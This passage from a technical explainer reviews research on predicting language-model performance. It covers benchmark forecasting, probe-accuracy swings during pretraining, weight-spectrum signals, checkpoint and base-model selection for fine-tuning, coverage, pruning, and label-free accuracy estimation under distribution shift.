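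Marin forecasts benchmark scores in two steps. It first predicts a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the probability of the correct answer or a loss, and then converts that into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. The first step is useful because a small model's accuracy may still be at chance while the probability it gives the correct answer improves. But where the curve is steep, a small error in the first step becomes a large error in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 30% to 90% while the loss falls by 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss becomes an error of 12 percentage points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested the method on Marin's models and found that the S-shaped curve fitted well, but the loss forecast became inaccurate when too many of the larger models were held out. The loss also followed a much less regular trend in models that were trained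 further after pretraining.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are most trustworthy when they stay within one model family trained on the same data and have been checked on held-out models for that benchmark.

### Swings that the loss does not show

A model's answers can change a lot during pretraining even when its loss curve is smooth. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models whose developers release their data and intermediate checkpoints. They used *probes*, short tests that take little compute and in which a superficial pattern suggests a wrong answer.

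One probe shows the model 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for 68 − 62. Continuing the sequence gives 33, while doing the arithmetic gives 6. OLMo3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, had the following results on such questions.

| Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

Accuracy collapsed and recovered within about 40 billion tokens, while the pretraining loss stayed smooth. Accuracy swung similarly on other probes, including ones with reversed labels, common misconceptions and trick questions. In another test, each prompt listed facts about a historical figure without giving the name. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B identified one of these figures about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions moved between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

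Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All scores are noisy | Ten common datasets, without the misleading patterns | Scores were stable |
| Accuracy exaggerates small changes | Probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one | The swings remained |
| The last training step disturbed the model | One more step, with various batch sizes and learning rates | Almost no change |
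| The weights were oscillating around a better model | Average the weights of five checkpoints | Smaller swings, but they remained |

They suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which prevails. As evidence, they continued training one checkpoint on text selected to favour either arithmetic or continuing the sequence, and performance on the probe became stable in the intended direction. The experiment was small, used only one probe, and does not show how the competition works inside the network.

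The model may also be changing less internally than the swings in accuracy suggest. Both rules fit all 32 examples, so the model may be nearly balanced between them, and a slight shift could then reverse almost every answer. The second test in the table does not rule this out, because probabilities can also change quickly near a balance point.

A checkpoint that did well on one probe also did not necessarily do well on others. With reversed labels, the correlation between results on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43, and the correlation between results on sentiment and topic classification was near zero.

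### Choosing a checkpoint with cheap probes

Despite these weak correlations, Wen and colleagues found an OLMo3-32B checkpoint that did well across the suite, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did poorly, at 4.9 trillion. They then gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training, the checkpoints were tested on whether they would continue a harmful answer that the researchers had begun. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%.

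The earlier checkpoint also did better on these tests than the final checkpoints of pretraining and the training stage that followed. More training had improved performance on material similar to the new training data, but had not improved these wider abilities. An engineer who always keeps the last checkpoint could therefore miss a better starting point.

The evidence is promising but limited to a few checkpoints of one model. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, and at that size a difference of 6.5 points is only about two standard errors. Practitioners can sensibly use the probes to shortlist checkpoints, then give each one a short round of the intended further training and compare the results on held-out tasks.

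In an appendix to the same study, the researchers tested whether complexity measures could replace the probes. They computed five kinds of measure from the model's internal activity or its gradients, including effective rank and a form of sharpness. For each measure, they picked the layer that correlated most strongly with probe performance. The average correlations across 14 datasets ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 in absolute value, but picking the best layer in the same way for a random score gave about 0.4.

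The results were also inconsistent. On one dataset, the effective rank of the model's activity had a correlation of 0.87 in one layer and −0.43 in another. Even in the same layer, some checkpoints that did well had a high rank and others had a low one. An engineer would need the probe results to know which layer to use and whether a high value was good, which removes the reason for using the measure.

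### Weight spectra as a warning of collapse

Monitoring the weights is easier to justify when a model trains on a small dataset for a very long time. Such a model may fit its training data early but perform poorly on new data for thousands of steps before suddenly improving, which is called *grokking*. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reports that performance on new data can later collapse, and proposes alpha as an early sign of this.

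Prakash and Martin extend that work in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). They trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits for 10 million steps (two million passes through the data). Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The table gives results without weight decay, with alpha averaged over two layers.

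| Stage | Steps | Average alpha | Correlation traps, first / second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the late improvement | 100,000 | 4.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Near the best test accuracy | 1 million | 2.9 | 0 / 0 |
| After the collapse | 10 million | 1.1 | 7.5 / 1 |

A *correlation trap* is an unusually large eigenvalue that remains after shuffling the entries of a weight matrix. Shuffling destroys correlations between weights, so the eigenvalue must have another cause, such as a few extreme weights or an average far from zero. For example, in a shuffled 200 by 200 matrix whose weights have variance 1 and mean 0.3, the mean alone contributes an eigenvalue of about $200\times0.3^2=18$ to $W^\top W/200$, far above the upper edge of 4 for random weights with mean zero.

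Prakash and Martin treat the traps as the main signal because they appeared at the onset of the collapse. Alpha fell below 2 just after accuracy had dropped substantially, so in this run it could be used to confirm the collapse but not to predict it. In a second experiment, where a small transformer learned modular addition, traps also appeared, but alpha rose after the collapse.

Traps can also make a network look worse than it is. With weight decay, the MNIST network ended with two traps in the first layer and one in the second, but its accuracy fell only slightly. Prakash and Martin also found many layers with an alpha below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but they did not show that those layers harm the models.

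If an engineer has no held-out data and is doing a long run on a small dataset, new traps are a reason to inspect earlier checkpoints. In single-pass pretraining, a general collapse would show up in the loss on the next batch.

### Layer-wise learning rates

Spectra can also help decide how to train each layer. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) gives layers with a higher alpha a larger learning rate, on the theory that they have learned less. *Asymmetric Looped Transformers* (2026) writes out the rule for a layer with exponent $\alpha_m$:

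$$\text{learning rate} = \text{base rate}\times\left[1 + 4\,\frac{\alpha_m-\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}\right]$$

If three layers have alphas of 2, 3 and 4, their learning rates are 1, 3 and 5 times the base rate. The software estimates alpha from the largest half of each layer's eigenvalues, updates the multipliers during the first 20% of training, and then keeps them fixed.

The rule raises the average learning rate, so a fair comparison needs several base rates. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* tests several, and at each one its method gave better predictions than a uniform rate, with less variation in alpha between layers. In one attention layer, alpha fell from 2.01 to 1.68. Martin and Hinrichs would read a value below 2 as overfitting, yet the model improved.

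*AlphaDecay* (2025) uses spectra to set weight decay separately for each part of a language model and also reports improvements. Both papers find heavier-tailed spectra in attention layers than in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Fixed multipliers for each layer type might therefore achieve much of the same gain, and comparing them with the spectral rule would show how much the measured alphas contribute. The improvements are useful either way, but they do not establish that alpha measures test error.

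### Stopping without a validation set

In ordinary early stopping, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes it, an engineer sets aside validation data, stops training when the validation error starts to rise, and keeps the weights with the lowest validation error. This is the best default, but with a very small dataset the engineer may want to train on every example.

Maren Mahsereci and others proposed an alternative in 2017 that compares the gradient with its own noise. For each weight, let $g$ be the average gradient over $B$ examples and $s^2$ the variance of the gradient from one example to another. If the true gradient were zero, $g^2$ would be about $s^2/B$ on average. The rule is to stop when

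$$\text{average over all weights of } \frac{B\,g^2}{s^2} < 1$$

With $B=100$ and $s^2=4$, noise alone gives an average squared gradient of $4/100 = 0.04$. A measured value above this, such as 0.09, is a reason to continue training, and a value below it, such as 0.03, is a reason to stop. The rule detects when the sample no longer gives a clear direction for improvement. It does not measure test error, and it assumes that the examples are independent and come from the target distribution.

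*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) develops another way to decide when to stop training when some training labels are wrong. The method counts the training examples whose predicted category changes from one pass through the data to the next. This count tends to fall while the network learns the general pattern and to rise when it starts to memorise the wrong labels, so the method stops training near the first low point. There is no clear reason for the method to work when the labels are clean.

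In single-pass pretraining, the loss usually keeps falling, so the decision is whether further improvement is worth the extra compute. For a model with 1 billion weights, under the law with interaction in the worked example, going from 20 to 40 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.11. Going from 100 to 200 billion lowers it by only 0.055, to 2.37, so each added token reduces the loss by about a tenth as much. Training a model with 2 billion weights on 100 billion tokens would take the same compute as the 200-billion-token run and give a predicted loss of 2.32, but the larger model would need more compute to use.

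## Fine-tuning and compressing a pretrained model

Most people who adapt a language model start from one someone else pretrained. They choose a base model, fine-tune it on the examples they have, decide when to stop, check which abilities it has lost, and sometimes shrink it. They care about the model's error on a different task after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss, the obvious basis for choosing a base model, estimates test loss on general text well but doesn't measure this error.

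### Pretraining loss as a guide

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, produced 50 versions of a 1-billion-weight model by varying the training objective, text and learning rate. They fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 pairs of versions, they checked whether a measurement made before fine-tuning correctly predicted which version would perform better afterwards.

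| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with a retrieved document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on next tokens | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on blanked-out passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on document questions, with five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss in nats, so it ranks models in the same order as loss. Choosing the model with the lower next-token perplexity was worse than choosing at random.

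The result depends heavily on the choice of models, because only 15 of the 50 were trained purely on next-token prediction. Many of the others were trained to fill in blanked-out passages, which made them worse at predicting the next token but often better after fine-tuning. On the standard text mixture, the five pure next-token models had perplexities of about 2.5 to 2.6 and scored 70 to 71 on commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning. The five pure gap-filling models had perplexities of 2.6 to 3.3 and scored 70 to 75. The study is therefore good evidence against comparing loss across training objectives, but weak evidence about models trained in the same way.

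A classifier that combined five measurements was right for 73 to 75% of pairs of models. Its accuracy was close to chance for the fifth of pairs with the most similar results and about 90% for the fifth with the largest differences. That is good enough for making a shortlist, and the best model was always among the classifier's top seven or eight.

Comparing loss across model families can also mislead. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested nine Qwen3 and Llama base models on four commercial tasks. Within each family, models with lower loss did better. But on some tasks the Llama models had lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size and scored worse.

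### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Even within one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best one to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model had improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, than one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on reasoning questions. OLMo-7B showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but by then it had been trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

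Springer and colleagues trace the decline to growing sensitivity. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, the ones with longer pretraining lost more. Their analysis of a two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Training learns the features of the data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in the two $d\times d$ weight matrices then adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The net change in the loss is

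$$\sigma\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)$$

If $2d\gamma^2 = 0.1$, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the disturbed model's loss by 0.2, while learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. Once pretraining reaches the features that raise this loss, more pretraining makes the disturbed model worse.

The number of pretraining tokens may not be the main cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity by about the same amount for every checkpoint saved before the rate began to fall. For later checkpoints, it changed the activity much more, and forgetting also rose. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, and the longer runs spent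 more steps at low rates, so those experiments cannot separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of low learning rates.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) directly tested how lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining affects fine-tuning. An 8-billion-weight model trained without the final decrease had a validation loss 0.127 nats above the best alternative, yet after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher on average across three benchmarks. At 1 billion weights, the loss was 0.071 nats higher and the final score 0.3 points better. These gains are small, but both times the model with the higher loss did better after fine-tuning. If a developer has released a checkpoint from before the learning rate fell, it is worth fine-tuning that one too, just as an earlier OLMo3-32B checkpoint was a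 better starting point than the last one.

### The coverage principle

Average loss can also mislead because it combines a model's results on all questions into one number. Many methods for improving a base model sample answers from it. *Best-of-N* draws $N$ answers and keeps the one a checker rates highest. Reinforcement learning rewards successful answers, so it has nothing to reward if the model never produces one.

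Suppose each question has exactly one good answer, and compare two base models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good answer | 0.9 on 80% of questions, 0.0001 on the rest | 0.1 on every question |
| Average loss, in nats | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| Questions solved in one attempt | 72% | 10% |
| Questions solved within 100 attempts | 80% | over 99.9% |

Model A has the lower loss and is better without further training, but Model B is a much better starting point for methods that sample many answers.

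Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise. For a data distribution $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, they define the *coverage profile* as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of answers, drawn from the data, to which the model gives a probability at least $N$ times too low, so smaller is better. At $N=100$ it is 20% for Model A and zero for Model B. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works well if and only if the coverage profile is good. The argument is less complete for reinforcement learning.

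Low loss does imply some coverage. If $\mathrm{KL}$ is the loss above the lowest achievable, summed over the whole answer, then $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/(\ln N - 1)$. For the two models, this gives limits of 53% and 64%, which rank them in the wrong order. The limit also gets looser for longer answers, because $\mathrm{KL}$ usually grows with their length.

The main theorem is a generalisation bound on coverage for the model that best fits the training data, assuming the model class contains the true distribution. The bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ does not depend directly on answer length, and one of its two terms shrinks as $N$ grows. But it still depends on the size of the model class, and Chen and colleagues call such measures of size conservative. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why next-token training can produce good coverage than for calculating a bound for a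 real network.

In their experiment on a graph-reasoning task, $\mathrm{KL}$ fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. When allowed many attempts, checkpoints chosen by a tournament designed to favour coverage solved more problems than the checkpoint with the lowest $\mathrm{KL}$. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A model first trained on the correct derivation of an answer reached about 85% accuracy after reinforcement learning, while the unmodified base model stalled near 10%.

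Nobody can measure the coverage profile of an ordinary language model, because the true probabilities in the data are unknown. *TailSFT* (2026) instead measures *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, at large $k$. This measure is noisy for hard questions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model with no correct answer in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 0.29%, at 95% confidence. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues avoid sampling by testing whether a base model can distinguish a good response from one with a deliberate fault. They report that scores on this test have a correlation above 90% with performance after post-training.

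### Ranking models by their features

For classification tasks, *transferability scores* rank candidate models using the labelled target data, without fine-tuning any of them. LEEP, an early one, works with a model that already sorts inputs into its own categories $z$. *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the calculation. Let $\theta(x_i)_z$ be the probability that the model gives to category $z$ for example $i$. From the $n$ target examples, estimate $\hat P(y\mid z)$, how often each target label $y$ goes with each old category. The score is then

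$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\Big(\sum_z \hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big)$$

Suppose a model classifies pictures as "cat" or "truck", and the target task has equal numbers of tigers and buses. If the model always gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for tigers and 0.1 for buses, then $\hat P(\text{tiger}\mid\text{cat}) = 0.9$. The sum for every picture is $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.82$, and the score is $\ln 0.82 = -0.20$. A model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every picture scores $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$.

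LogME uses the model's features instead of its output categories. *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains that LogME calculates how probable the target labels are under a linear model on top of those features, averaged over all possible weights of the linear model. The free-energy score described earlier estimates a similar quantity without data.

Results vary widely between tasks. On two datasets of surgical videos, *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) found a Kendall's $\tau$ of about 0.83 between LogME and accuracy after fine-tuning, while another score, TransRate, had a slight negative correlation. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) ranked pretrained image networks for several medical datasets and found no score with a positive correlation on all of them. According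 to *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025), researchers have tested many of these scores on largely the same small set of older image networks, so a good published result may not hold for newer candidates.

A short trial run shows how a model responds to training, which features measured before training cannot. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final result of fine-tuning from descriptions of the dataset and measurements taken during a brief standard run. Across more than 1,300 runs on one 7-billion-weight model, it did better than extrapolating from the early part of training. With two or three candidate models, the simplest approach is still to fine-tune them all briefly and compare their held-out errors.

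### Overfitting on a few hundred examples

LoRA trains only pairs of thin matrices, but in O'Neill and colleagues' standard setting these still contain roughly 250 million weights, about 3% as many as Qwen3-8B has. With 300 examples, that is over 800,000 trainable weights per example, compared with about 30 for the image classifiers that memorised random labels. A training error near zero is therefore almost no guide to the error on new cases.

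Held-out loss can also rise while held-out accuracy stays the same. Suppose a two-category classifier gets eight of ten held-out examples right. Early in training, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on those eight and 0.3 on the other two, for an average loss of 0.42. After more passes through the data, it is overconfident, and those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The accuracy is still 80%, but the loss has risen to 0.93.

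O'Neill and colleagues saw this pattern with 5,000 examples. Validation loss reached its minimum after about two passes. After eight passes it had risen by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, while the task score held steady or improved. The task score is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers had refined the training examples until those examples passed the same evaluation. New examples helped more than extra passes over the old ones. Using 10,000 examples instead of 5,000, for the same number of training steps, lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. With only a few hundred examples, validation loss may reach its minimum after a different number of passes, so it is worth saving a checkpoint after each one.

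### Choosing among ten checkpoints with 100 examples

A small validation set makes that choice unreliable. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 random examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage points. Comparisons between checkpoints are less noisy because all checkpoints are scored on the same examples. If exactly one of two checkpoints is right on 10% of examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

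If all ten checkpoints have a true accuracy of 80%, the winner will score about 83.4% on average, by luck alone. If one has a true accuracy of 83% and the other nine 80%, the best one will score highest on the validation set only about 45% of the time. With 1,000 examples, it will score highest about 99% of the time. These figures assume normally distributed errors. The winner's score is also too optimistic to report, so the final estimate should come from examples not used to choose the checkpoint.

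*Cross-validation* makes better use of scarce labels. A practitioner with 300 examples can divide them into five parts and train five models, each on four parts, then test each model on the part left out of its training.

| Method | Training runs | Examples scored | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out 60 examples | 1 | 60 | 5.2 points |
| Five-part cross-validation | 5, plus a final one | 300 | about 2.3 points |
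| Weight-based signal | 1 | 0 | none available |

The 2.3-point figure is slightly too low because the five training sets overlap. Cross-validation assesses a training recipe, such as "two passes at this learning rate", rather than a particular model. The practitioner then uses the best recipe to train on all 300 examples. For LoRA on a small dataset, five extra runs usually take little enough compute to make this the best option. Someone who needs a guaranteed error rate can still use a held-out bound or one of the certificates for prompts and fine-tuned classifiers.

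The evidence for weight-based signals is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Within each group of runs that shared a model, task and method, the rank correlation between test loss and task score was between −0.38 and −0.88, so lower loss went with better results. Sharpness predicted task score less well than loss in every group, and in one group its correlation had the wrong sign. Among the base models, its correlation was −0.90, but this weakened to about −0.15 after the researchers accounted for model size.

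### Measuring what fine-tuning removes

A validation set for the new task does not measure whether the model has become worse at other tasks. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a test of following general instructions. The 8-billion-weight base model scored 0.78. Full fine-tuning on a customer-support task lowered the score to 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. LoRA did not prevent the decline. Training on any one of the four tasks also lowered the score on each of the others, by between 0.05 and 0.44.

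Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 billion weights at various learning rates. At the same training loss, the models trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability. The researchers recommend using the lowest rate that does not harm performance on the new task.

An average score can hide losses when gains offset them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a base model solved 238 of 377 programming problems at least once. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, it solved 228, having lost 22 problems and gained 12. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a problem may not solve it in a limited number of attempts. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that even a higher pass@k does not show that a model has kept its earlier abilities. The safest check is to run the old and new models on the same general questions and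 list the ones that only the old model solved.

### Alpha as a guide to pruning and adapters

Some users also need a smaller model. *Pruning* sets a share of the weights to zero, and the simplest approach removes the same share from every layer. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, remove less from layers with a low alpha, on the theory that these have learned more. They average alpha over the matrices in each block of the transformer and convert it into a share by linear scaling:

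$$\text{share removed} = \eta\left[s_1 + (s_2-s_1)\,\frac{\alpha_i-\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}\right]$$

The constants $s_1$ and $s_2$ set how uneven the shares are, and $\eta$ adjusts the total. For example, if three equally sized blocks have alphas of 2, 3 and 4, with $s_1 = 0.8$ and $s_2 = 1.2$, then removing 70% overall requires $\eta = 0.7$, and the shares are 56%, 70% and 84%.

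The next table shows LLaMA-7B after pruning 70% of its weights. Wanda and SparseGPT are methods for choosing which weights to remove within a layer. OWL is an earlier rule for deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, based on unusually large activations. Accuracy is averaged over seven tasks.

| Pruning method | Division between layers | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.7 | 60.1% |
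| Wanda | Equal | 85.8 | 36.7% |
| Wanda | OWL | 24.6 | 43.4% |
| Wanda | AlphaPruning | 23.9 | 44.4% |
| SparseGPT | Equal | 26.3 | 41.5% |
| SparseGPT | OWL | 19.5 | 44.7% |
| SparseGPT | AlphaPruning | 18.5 | 45.5% |

AlphaPruning clearly beats pruning every layer equally, but most of that gain comes from pruning layers unequally, which OWL also does. Fine-tuning the pruned model shrinks the gain. After light LoRA training, the model pruned with SparseGPT reached 49.0% with equal pruning and 49.5% with AlphaPruning. At other pruning levels, from 50 to 80%, the gain after fine-tuning was between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Hu and colleagues later improved the method by correcting for matrix shape.

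*AlphaLoRA* (2024) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, using estimates of how well each layer has trained to decide how many LoRA modules it gets. The possible gain depends on how scarce adapter capacity is. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, halving the width of every adapter from 64 to 32 raised validation loss by less than 0.003 nats, so capacity was plentiful and moving it between layers could hardly have mattered. A fair test of the method would also compare it with the simple rule of giving later layers more modules.

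Lu and colleagues found that allocating pruning across layers by alpha worked better than allocating it by the norms of the weights. This gives some support to the theory that a low alpha marks a well-trained layer, but does not validate it. In LLaMA-7B, alpha is generally lower in early layers and higher in later ones, so the method mostly prunes later layers more. A rule based only on a layer's position might achieve much of the same gain.

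Lu and colleagues also tried *low-rank compression*, which discards a matrix's smallest singular values and their directions. The opposite rule worked better here, with low-alpha layers compressed more. They suggest this is because pruning disturbs the whole spectrum, while low-rank compression keeps the large values that dominate a heavy-tailed layer. That explanation relies only on the geometry of the matrix, so it would hold whether or not the layer had learned anything useful. It also fits the reset experiments, in which alpha poorly predicted which layers a network needed.

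## Estimating accuracy without labelled test data

After choosing and adapting a model, a practitioner often has many inputs from the place where it will run, but few labels for them. A hospital, for example, can export thousands of new scans long before a radiologist can label them. In 2021 and 2022, researchers developed three ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its predictions on unlabelled inputs. Below, the *source* is the distribution for which the practitioner has labels, and the *target* is the distribution on which they will use the model.

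### Confidence above a threshold

A classifier gives each category a probability, and the largest of these is its confidence. The average confidence on target inputs is a good estimate of accuracy if the model is *calibrated* there, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration on the source rarely carries over to a new target, so Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a threshold $t$:

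$$\Pr_{\text{source}}[\text{confidence}<t] = \text{source error}, \qquad \text{estimated target error} = \Pr_{\text{target}}[\text{confidence}<t]$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions on each distribution and gets seven of the source predictions right.

| Data | Confidences |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45 |
| Target | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.83, 0.71, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.41 |

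The source error is 30%, so three source confidences must fall below the threshold. Any value between 0.66 and 0.74 works, for example 0.70. Five target confidences are below 0.70, which gives an estimated accuracy of 50%. Using the average target confidence as the estimate gives 71%, but the model is overconfident even on the source, where its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 70%. Subtracting the fall in average confidence, about 9 points, from the source accuracy gives a third estimate of 61%.

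The method assumes only that, on the target, as many wrong predictions fall above the threshold as right ones fall below it. It does not matter which three source predictions were wrong.

On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, the threshold method's accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. This version of the threshold method first recalibrated the model on source data and measured confidence by the entropy of all the probabilities, not just the largest one.

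### Disagreement between copies

Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree on about as many new inputs as each gets wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds:

$$\mathbb E[\text{disagreement between two copies}] = \mathbb E[\text{test error of one copy}]$$

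Disagreement does not have to equal error, since two networks with a 10% error rate could disagree on anything from 0 to 20% of inputs. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two are equal if the copies are calibrated as a group. Among photographs that 80% of copies would call a cat and 20% a dog, two random copies disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the copies are calibrated, 80% of these photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, so a random copy is also wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If only half show cats, the copies are not calibrated, and the error is 50% while the disagreement is still 32%.

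Disagreement correlated strongly with test error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with Kendall's $\tau$ generally above 0.85. The correlation fell to about 0.6 among networks that all used data augmentation, or all did without it. For copies trained on the same data, disagreement tended to slightly underestimate test error. The error was up to 1.3 times the disagreement, so 10% disagreement could mean 13% error.

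Training a second copy of the network doubles the training compute. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Output Discrepancy for Loss Estimation-Based Active Learning*, instead compare the outputs of two checkpoints from a single run. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a large difference on an input implies a large loss during the steps between the checkpoints. A small difference does not imply a small loss, because a network whose outputs have stopped changing can still be wrong.

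### A line through many models

Miller and others had noticed that, for many shifts, target accuracy follows source accuracy along a straight line once both are on a suitable scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Finding $a$ and $b$ this way takes target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that the agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. Their simplest method has four steps:

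1. Run several networks on labelled source data and unlabelled target data.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on each.
3. Convert the agreement rates with $\Phi^{-1}$ and fit $a$ and $b$.
4. Put a network's source accuracy into the line and convert the result back.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of test images for CIFAR-10, the agreement line has $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. A network with 95% source accuracy has $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$, which the line maps to 1.205, for an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

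The method assumes that the line for agreement coincides with the line for accuracy. Baek and colleagues observed this only for neural networks and cannot explain it. A user can at least check whether the agreement rates lie on a line. The fit was very close for six of the eight main shifts ($R^2$ of 0.97 or more) and poor for the other two, the tissue images of Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, where accuracy did not follow a line either.

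The table gives each method's average error in percentage points. The line method here is a refined version that also uses each network's agreement with the others on the target.

| Target | Line | Threshold | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

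The line method did better than these two alternatives even where its assumption failed, although average confidence was slightly better on iWildCam, with an error of 4.5 points. The line method also worked with checkpoints from a single run instead of separately trained networks, with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### Same inputs, different labels

No method for estimating accuracy without labelled test data can work for every distribution shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, target accuracy can be determined only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the target's labelling rule.

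A simplified hospital example shows why. At the old hospital, half of the patients have a disease. A blood test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and a model predicts the disease whenever the test is positive. It is wrong for 20% of patients. At a new hospital, the share of positive tests is 42% instead of 60%. There are two common assumptions about what has changed:

- *Covariate shift*: a given test result still means the same thing. As before, 25% of patients with a positive test are healthy and 12.5% of those with a negative test are sick. The model's error is 0.42 × 25% + 0.58 × 12.5%, or about 18%.
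- *Label shift*: the test still behaves the same way in sick and healthy people, but fewer people are sick. A positive rate of 42% then means that 20% are sick, and the error is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

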